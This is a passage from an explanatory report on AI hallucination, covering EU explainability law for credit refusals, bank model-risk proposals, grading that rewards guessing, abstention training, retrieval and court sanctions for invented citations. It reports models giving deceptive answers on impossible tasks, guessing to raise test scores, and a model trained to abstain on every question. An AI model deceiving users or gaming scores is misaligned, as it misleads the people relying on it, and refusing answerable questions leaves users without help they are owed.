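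Article 15 also requires suppliers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but sets no minimum. An accuracy figure of 95% means little unless the supplier states whether it refers to individual claims or whole answers, and who labelled them.

Articles 13 to 15 were due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The articles are in Chapter III of the Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most of that chapter's duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Some duties start later, and the European Parliament, in *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), expects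 the Act to take full effect in 2028.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in Chapter IX, so a postponement of Chapter III doesn't directly change the article's original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines. A bank that uses AI to refuse credit would be unwise to assume it has until December 2027 to prepare explanations, especially since data protection law already requires some.

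### Reasons for an automated refusal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person (Article 22). When a company makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 doesn't require a company to explain every chatbot answer, so a customer who is told the wrong fee isn't entitled under this rule to an explanation of how the model produced it.

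The EU's Court of Justice clarified the duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

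The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful. It must also be intelligible, which rules out many of the most detailed explanations. The table compares four kinds of explanation that a bank might give someone whose loan application a model has refused.

| Explanation | What it can tell the applicant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much income or debt contributed to the result | What change would have led to approval |
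| Attribution graph | Some of the model's intermediate steps | What those steps mean to a person without technical training |
| Self-explanation | Readable reasons | Whether those reasons influenced the result |
| Counterfactual | That 15% less debt would have led to approval | Why the model gives debt that weight |

A counterfactual identifies a change in the input that would have changed the result, so it comes closest to what the Court suggested. The bank can test it without access to the model's internals by altering the application and running it again. Because a language model's output can vary, one run of each version isn't enough. If the model refuses the original application in 19 of 20 runs and the altered one in 1 of 20, the statement about debt is well supported. It may still be incomplete, since a higher income might also have led to approval and the bank chooses which change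 to mention. The applicant would probably also need to know which data the bank used and whether a person reviewed the result. The bank's records can show both.

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by lawyers at Debevoise, argues that human decisions are also largely unknowable, and that firms can already explain most decisions made with generative AI as well as they are expected to explain human ones. This standard is reasonable for much internal work, but it may not satisfy the GDPR, whose duty to explain the logic behind a decision applies specifically to automated decisions.

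### Allowing models that nobody can fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that, under existing bank guidance, a model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, which ironically brings stricter demands for explanation. According to CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on their paper, applying the guidance strictly would in effect ban the most advanced models.

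The paper lists weaknesses of methods such as LIME and SHAP, including instability, unfaithfulness and the lack of an agreed measure of correctness. It therefore recommends using several methods together and requiring more explanation when the stakes are higher. Developers would also have to justify a complex model by comparing how it and simpler models perform in a range of scenarios.

The more consequential proposal is a waiver that would let a bank use a model falling somewhat short of the explainability standard if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would need safeguards such as frequent tests of output consistency, human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme situations. It would also have to be ready to stop using a high-impact model quickly.

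Supervisors would set tighter limits on models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. They might allow these models only for some kinds of risk, or raise the "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement. Under Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, the standard floor is 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets calculated with the standard method. If that method gives €100 billion, the bank's models can't bring the total below €72.5 billion. A floor of 85%, for example, would limit the reduction to €15 billion, which would reduce the damage from a model that underestimates risk.

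CDBF rightly doubts the condition that the explainability gap be small, because nobody can measure the gap reliably without an agreed measure of a correct explanation. The case for a waiver also depends on complex models performing better, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the view of Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

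Some of the safeguards are weaker for language models than the paper implies. The paper attributes hallucinations to unlikely random draws during sampling, but a consistency test would miss an error that the model repeats every time, such as always quoting the same wrong charge. Human oversight is also limited because people often accept a model's wrong answers.

### Hsu's proposal to focus on fixing errors

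Hsu would drop the requirement to understand the model. He first proposed this in a working paper, *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (Hsu, 2025), and Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* describes the idea as "decision-focused". He compares a conventional risk model to a mechanical watch, in which a technician can find and replace the broken part. Nobody can yet do this with a language model, so he argues that regulators should ask whether a bank can see enough of the system's work to find out why it failed and fix it.

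One of Hsu's three techniques is to read the model's chain of thought. Another, for systems in which several models work together, is to log each model's actions and tool use. The third, which he describes in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, replaces a broad request with a series of narrow prompts written by a bank's compliance staff. In his example, an investigation into possible money laundering, staff use ten prompts instead of asking whether a transaction is suspicious. Among other things, the prompts tell the model to summarise the transaction, mark each warning sign as true or false, give a risk score, write a narrative and recommend whether to report the case. If the recommendation is wrong because the model overlooked a match on a sanctions list, a reviewer can find the step where that happened and revise its prompt.

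The advantage is that staff can compare many intermediate outputs with outside records. For example, checking a name against a sanctions list is useful even if the model's stated reasoning is unfaithful, because the list doesn't depend on the model. But other steps in the example rely on the model to explain or check its own work. In one, the model lists the five main drivers of the risk score with percentage weights, but nothing ensures that those weights reflect what determined the score. In another, the model validates the narrative it wrote, so it may miss errors it made when writing it.

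Dividing the task also creates more places for errors. A chain of ten steps, each right 98% of the time, succeeds only 82% of the time if errors are independent and any error spoils the result. Hsu concedes that such chains can become brittle at scale and are vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the input. A revised prompt may also introduce new mistakes, so the bank has to repeat all its tests after each repair. A record that helps staff fix the system may not give a refused applicant an explanation they could use.

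### Whether governance programmes reduce errors

There is little direct evidence that governance programmes make answers more accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed regulations and research, and Hsu gave a worked example, but neither compared error rates before and after a bank adopted the measures. NIST wrote in its 2024 draft that the scale and impact of confabulated content were difficult to estimate, which makes any reduction hard to demonstrate.

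Much of what a programme produces is evidence that a control is operating. A log may show that staff reviewed all 575 flagged answers on the day they appeared, but not whether they recognised the 80 errors among them. Incident counts can also be misleading. A bank that improves its monitoring will find more errors, so its reported total may rise even if the actual number falls.

Individual controls have better support. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, which removed most dead links because the models could replace bad addresses before finishing. Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays of uncertainty and found that they did not make people's answers more accurate. Together, these results suggest that a flag reduces errors more reliably when it triggers a correction than when it only informs a reader, though the two studies dealt with very different errors.

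The bank in the example could measure its classifier's effect in a limited trial. It would randomly assign conversations to two groups, withholding flagged answers in one and only recording the scores in the other. Staff who didn't know which group each answer came from would then label a sample of the answers customers received. With the figures used earlier, about 1% of those answers would be wrong in the group where nothing was withheld, and 0.2% in the other. About 1,500 labelled answers from each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. The bank would also have to count the right answers it withheld, about 5% of all right answers in this example, and find out whether those customers got the information some other way.

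## Preventing errors through training data, abstention and source documents

A bank that withholds flagged answers deals with errors its model has already made. Developers can also try to prevent errors by changing the model's training data, training it to say "I don't know", or giving it documents to answer from. How well these methods work depends partly on why models invent answers instead of abstaining.

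### Why error-free training text would not be enough

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Even if the text contains no errors, the model will learn that a date follows "Her birthday is" but will find no pattern from which to work out a birthday that the text never mentions. It is likely to produce a date anyway.

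"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

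A more general result links writing statements to judging them. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random plausible errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this rule misjudges a share m of the mix, the model's own error rate is

err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures poor calibration. A birthday question has two valid responses, the date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If m is 0.10 and δ is 0, at least 19% of the model's responses will be wrong. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it trains the model to match the probabilities in the text.

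This doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because later training can change the model. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and returned "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would also predict ordinary text poorly, so its δ would be large.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and use test scores to choose between versions. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score an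 abstention lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer and to state the penalty in the question. The average score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above | Average score for answering at 60% |
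|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it scores −51 and the newer one scores −4.

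### Replies to the argument

The argument shows that guessing raises scores on common tests, but not how much hallucination in real models comes from this incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model may invent a fact because it can't recall it or because training rewarded it for answering, and that the argument doesn't separate these causes empirically. To separate them, the study compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to find the fact in both cases, but the honest answer differs.

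In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to make its best guess. Without the instruction, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. With it, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer. Because its knowledge was the same in both runs, the experiment shows that willingness to guess can greatly change the error rate, but not that test scores made earlier models so willing to guess.

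Stating a penalty may not be enough to make a model act on it. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that raising the stated reward for abstaining barely changed how often open models abstained. It also cites RiskEval, a study that found models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty, but got better results by applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence afterwards. A developer may therefore do better to set the threshold in software than to explain it to the model.

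Another objection is commercial. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing accepts that the proposed scoring would reduce hallucinations but argues that it would harm the user experience. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and few people would keep using a chatbot that declined this often. But SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be hard, and a model would decline ordinary questions less often. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. They also concede that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

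### Curating training data

Developers curate training data by removing false, outdated or low-quality text, which should reduce the errors that a model copies. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated conspiracy theories and other falsehoods from their training text. Curation can't supply facts that the text never mentions, and deleting documents may leave more facts mentioned only once.

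The effect of data filtering on hallucination is hard to isolate because developers usually change the data and the training methods together. For example, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" for GPT-5 but does not say how much of the model's improvement came from it.

Adding text from a specialist field to the training data doesn't reliably prevent hallucinations either. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models on medical tasks. The median share of responses without hallucinations was about 77% for the general models and 51% for those specialised in medicine. This shows that a model sold as medical may be less reliable than a good general one. It doesn't prove that medical text made the specialised models worse, because the models also differed in size and in the rest of their training.

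### Avoiding unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with ideal answers. A company might use it to teach a model about its products. But examples containing facts that are new to the model can also teach it to produce answers that aren't based on anything it has learned.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on new information affects hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, the hallucination rate can fall at first and then rise. The models learned examples that fitted their existing knowledge faster than those with new facts, and hallucinations increased as they eventually learned the new facts. Stopping training early therefore avoids much of the increase. Another precaution is to ask the model each question before fine-tuning, then remove the ones it can't answer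 or change their target answer to "I don't know". Facts about a company's products, which change often, are usually better kept in documents that the model can read when it answers.

### Training a model to abstain

Changing target answers in this way is one method of abstention training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites several studies in which fine-tuning taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. A second method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward might be 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

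Reinforcement learning can make a model abstain too often. The same paper cites a model that learned to abstain every time. This may happen because a model that is right on 30% of questions gets an average reward of −0.4 if it answers every question and 0 if it answers none. Once it stops answering, it no longer gets the rewards that would teach it which questions it can answer correctly.

OpenAI trained GPT-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. OpenAI reports that when the images were removed from questions about charts, the model gave a deceptive response in 9% of cases, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. When a browsing tool was broken, the rates were 11% and 61%. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. GPT-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions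 where it should have, and o3 on 44%. A false assumption in a question may be harder to notice than a missing image.

Developers can also add abstention without retraining the model. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The share of wrong answers equals the accuracy minus the published score that applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

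| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by 30 points and right answers by 7. That trade-off is good for most uses, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the two answers agreed, and methods that compare samples are known to miss such errors.

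When the question included the rule for scoring abstentions, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weak evidence about abstention, because in that condition the system picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

### Supplying documents or web search

With retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt, so the model can use facts from them instead of relying on its training. In the test by Kossen and colleagues, adding passages that contained the answers tripled Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia questions. That is close to the best case, because a real search may not find the right passage.

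OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking and o3 with web browsing on and off. The models wrote long answers about concepts and about particular people, places and things, as well as biographies of notable people. Another copy of o3 listed the factual claims in their responses and checked them on the web. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong with and without browsing.

| Prompts | GPT-5-thinking, browsing off | GPT-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
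|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which depend on many details about one person. It removed about three-quarters of the errors there for both o3 and GPT-5-thinking. Changing the model helped even more, since GPT-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three kinds of prompt.

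These rates are per claim, so a rate of 1% would still leave at least one error in about 39% of answers with 50 independent claims. The checker searched the same web as the models, so it may have accepted some falsehoods they had found there.

OpenAI found that GPT-5-thinking gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. On SimpleQA without the web, it still got 40% of the questions wrong, compared with 46% for o3. The model's error rate can therefore be about 1% or 40%, depending on the questions, what counts as one item and whether it can search.

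OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests a newer model, Astra, on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measures whether Astra makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, most clearly at settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on such cases are much higher than in normal use. Selecting conversations this way may also favour Astra. If some of the reports concerned Sol's answers, the test includes questions chosen because Sol had failed on them, and even Sol might do better on a second attempt.

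### Why retrieval leaves errors

Legal research tools can still hallucinate when they retrieve documents before answering. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, depending on the product. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%, so retrieval helped, but not enough for a lawyer to rely on the answers. The products and their underlying models have since changed, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current versions.

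Tests of legal AI have become stricter since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also describes Harvey LAB-AA, a test with 120 legal tasks. The test compares each piece of work with the source documents and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

Errors also persist in finance. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested agents on financial tasks and counted a claim as hallucinated only if the agent's own record didn't support it and outside evidence refuted it. Four combinations of GPT models and agent software made such claims in at most 3.1% of responses, while eight other combinations did so in at least 16.5%. Accounting for these errors in the score moved a system using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from first place to fourth and one using GPT-5.6 Sol from fifth to first.

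Retrieving documents doesn't help with some mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. A search may also find nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess in that case. Retrieval therefore works best in a model that abstains when the documents don't contain the answer.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores retrieval products by giving 1 point for each correct answer, deducting 4 for each wrong one and giving none for declining to answer. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. A product that answers 90% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly averages 0.50 points per question, while one that answers 70% correctly and 2% incorrectly and declines the rest averages 0.62. The products aren't told about the penalty, so the test measures how cautious they are as sold.

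### Reading the AA-Omniscience figures

AA-Omniscience measures what a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Models get no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The net score is

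100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The hallucination rate is a separate figure:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, rather than by the total number of answers it gave.

In version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures means it got about 12% wrong, and the other 9% were abstentions or partly correct answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, though rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 51% to 63%. Artificial Analysis lists the three lowest rates as 4%, 4% and 8%, all for other models, which is consistent with this calculation but doesn't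 confirm the exact figure.

Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in 2025, got 36% of the questions right and had a net score of 4.8, so it got about 31% wrong. The same calculation gives it a rate of about 49%. The questions have changed, but the comparison suggests that scores have risen mainly because models can answer more questions correctly, not because they abstain more often when they can't.

Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. When they don't get a question right, they almost always abstain or give a partly correct answer. But they get fewer questions right than Claude. Settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. The Gemini versions therefore score no higher than 64, which at a 4% hallucination rate means they got at most about 66% of questions right. A low rate doesn't show that a model is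 useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, and a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%.

Someone who wants as many right answers as possible, and can check them, would do better with Claude. Of the questions it answered rightly or wrongly, it got about 13% wrong. Someone who can't check the answers may prefer a model that abstains more. Suppose such a model gets 50% of all questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, which makes it wrong on 2% of all questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, this model scores 48 per 100 questions and Claude scores 67. If an error loses 4 points, it scores 42 and Claude scores 31. The more cautious model is the better choice when an error does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

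## Rules on use, and how prevention compares with detection

An organisation that licenses a model can't change how the developer trained it, but it can decide what staff use it for and what they must do with its answers. Courts and regulators can set similar rules for others. These rules may ban certain uses, limit people to approved models and sources, require a person to check the output, or make someone responsible for errors.

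Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, class a method as prevention if it changes data or training to reduce hallucinations, and as detection if it finds them after they occur. Rules on use can also prevent hallucinations, by banning use so that no answer is generated, or detect them, by requiring people to verify answers.

### What the rules require

The bank in the earlier example could bar its assistant from quoting early repayment charges and have it refer customers who ask about them to staff. If everyone complies, a ban prevents all AI errors in that use, but it also prevents all helpful answers. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), US judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose AI use. Bans are hard to enforce because a judge can't tell from a fluent brief whether a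 person or an AI wrote it.

The output of approved tools still needs to be checked. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had relied on legal propositions from an AI tool by Westlaw, a major legal database, without confirming them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes this case and a Texas proposal that would require anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and accounts of rulings are not fabricated.

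Assigning responsibility gives a particular person a reason to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief containing invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine the third, who accepted responsibility and said he had received the brief at the last minute.

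### Court filings after the rules

In April 2025, Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dealt with incorrect citations in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, an order in the case called for confirmation that a filing had "undergone a human review for accuracy and completeness".

Nine months later, lawyers in another case before the same court filed a brief with fictitious citations and invented quotations. According to Will's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), opposing counsel reported the errors, and the next day the lawyer who had signed the brief filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Will ruled that a lawyer can't fulfill the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

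*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa's blog post on the outcome, reports that the firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and that more than 200 employees had completed training. The lawyer who filed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and he did not verify the authorities himself before filing. Will spared the firm because of its safeguards and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

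In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion containing hallucinations. In its letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm said that it had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" but that staff had not followed the policies. PYMNTS reports that a second internal review also missed the errors and that opposing counsel found them.

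Such cases are becoming more common. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, involving 803 people representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October. A law firm's policy doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, so many of these cases would still occur even if every firm complied perfectly.

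### The KPMG report

In October 2025, KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI agents. It withdrew the report in 2026, after UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its descriptions of their AI systems. A spokesperson said that KPMG was investigating and expected staff to follow its guidelines, which include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", as quoted in The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*.

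GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations. Only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero attributes the errors to AI. It sells the citation checker used in the investigation, so it has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but it published its verdict on each citation.

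GPTZero's staff then compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims that cited them. They judged that 12 sources supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. One claim, that a Japanese railway used AI agents to predict disruptions, cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI, so a tool that checked only whether the press release existed would have missed the problem.

Other large consultancies have had similar problems. Deloitte revised a $290,000 report for the Australian government that cited non-existent papers (Fortune, 2025), and EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 (AB magazine).

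### What failures reveal about the rules

These cases show that a written duty to verify can fail even at firms with money, training and expert staff. They don't show how often such duties work, because trackers omit briefs whose authors found and removed false citations. The count of bad briefs can also rise even when a rule works. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% contain an invented citation. The next year a new rule halves that rate, but lawyers file 400,000 such briefs. The number of bad briefs doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, but without the rule it would have been 4,000.

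Badalova and Mayr describe a study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Because these are rates rather than counts, growth in the number of papers alone can't explain the tenfold rise. But the rise may come from more authors using AI, so it doesn't show whether journals' rules reduced errors among authors who use it.

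Ordinary review also misses most invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of citations to non-existent works passed moderation at arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Moderators don't set out to audit reference lists, so a targeted check could catch many more.

Courts could measure a rule's effect with a trial like the one suggested for the bank, by introducing the rule in some places before others and comparing random samples of filings.

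### Prevention and detection in the same system

Few studies measure prevention and detection in the same system, and figures from separate tests aren't comparable. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, for example, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured the two separately. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025. The rate of invented citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

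In another test, AI agents looked for errors in excerpts from legal briefs. The researchers had planted most of the errors. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of them, but only 41% of its flags were correct. One can't use that 84% to estimate how many of the citations models invent would go undetected, because the planted errors included wrong page numbers and altered quotations as well as invented cases.

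Three studies allow some comparison within one system. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tutor built on Llama-3.1-8B and tested on 600 questions. With a careful prompt alone, 16.8% of the tutor's claims were unsupported. Retrieving course material lowered this to 10.8%. The full system, which also had teaching rules and a separate model to verify each claim, lowered it to 4.9%. Without the verifier, the rate rose to 10.0%.

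Retrieval and verification thus appear to help about equally, by six and five percentage points. However, the outcome measured was close to what the verifier checks, which favours the verifier. A simpler version with retrieval and teaching rules but no verifier had an unsupported-claim rate of 7.9%, so the verifier's contribution may be nearer three points. At its default setting, the verifier also needlessly refused or regenerated 9.7% of safe responses. A stricter setting cut unsupported claims to 3.8% but raised needless refusals and regenerations to 18.6%.

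Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested each approach alone and both together. The preventive measure was an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient. The detector computed

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where A is agreement among three sampled answers, P is how well the answer survives a rewording of the question, and C is the share of its main words that appear in the supplied text. It blocked answers with S above 0.55. The table gives the share of 50 questions that each model answered when it should have abstained.

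| Model | Neither | Instruction | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction did better here, but 40 of the 50 questions called for abstention, so a model that always abstained would also have scored 0%. On the ten answerable questions, the instruction made both GPT-4o models decline one, while the detector blocked none. The detector mostly failed when two sources conflicted, because a model would choose one source and repeat that source's answer consistently. For example, with A = 1, P = 0.5 and C = 0.3, S is only 0.40, so the answer passes.

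In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to find likely hallucinations in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, rewarding retractions and corrections that other probes rated as good. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. They attribute 10 percentage points of this reduction to the trained model's own answers, 13 to the repair of flagged claims, and 35 to inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made later errors less common.

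Most of the improvement therefore required a detector to be running, even though the detector caught only 56% of the hallucinations. But prevention and detection can't be fully separated in these results, because probes supplied the training rewards and the inserted corrections prevented later errors. The same grading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results.

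### A comparison on 1,000 answers

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A preventive measure that turns half of the wrong answers into right ones leaves 50 errors. A detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones sends 80 wrong and 90 right answers to reviewers. If the reviewers fix three-quarters of the errors they see, 40 errors remain, but they have to check 170 answers.

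With both measures, the detector receives 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. It flags 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. Reviewers check these 135 answers and fix 30 errors, which leaves 20.

This result assumes that prevention removes a typical mix of errors, but it may remove mainly the easy ones. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy and 50 are hard, and the detector catches 48 of the easy ones and 32 of the hard ones, which is still 80% overall. If prevention removes all the easy errors, the detector flags only 32 of the remaining 50. If reviewers then fix three-quarters of the flagged errors, 26 errors remain.

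Hard errors may also be harder for people to recognise. Suppose reviewers would have fixed 44 of the 48 easy errors but only 16 of the 32 hard ones. Their overall rate is still three-quarters, but after prevention they fix only 16 errors and leave 34.

| Measures | Errors left | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Prevention | 50 | 0 |
| Detection and review | 40 | 170 |
| Both, if they act independently | 20 | 135 |
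| Both, if the detector misses more hard errors | 26 | 127 |
| Both, if reviewers also miss more hard errors | 34 | 127 |

In the last case, adding prevention to detection removes only six more errors, because reviewers would have fixed the other 44 that it prevents, but it also saves 43 reviews. If prevention instead removed the 50 hard errors, the two measures together would leave only six errors after 143 reviews. An organisation should therefore test a detector on the errors that remain after prevention, rather than on those the system made before it.

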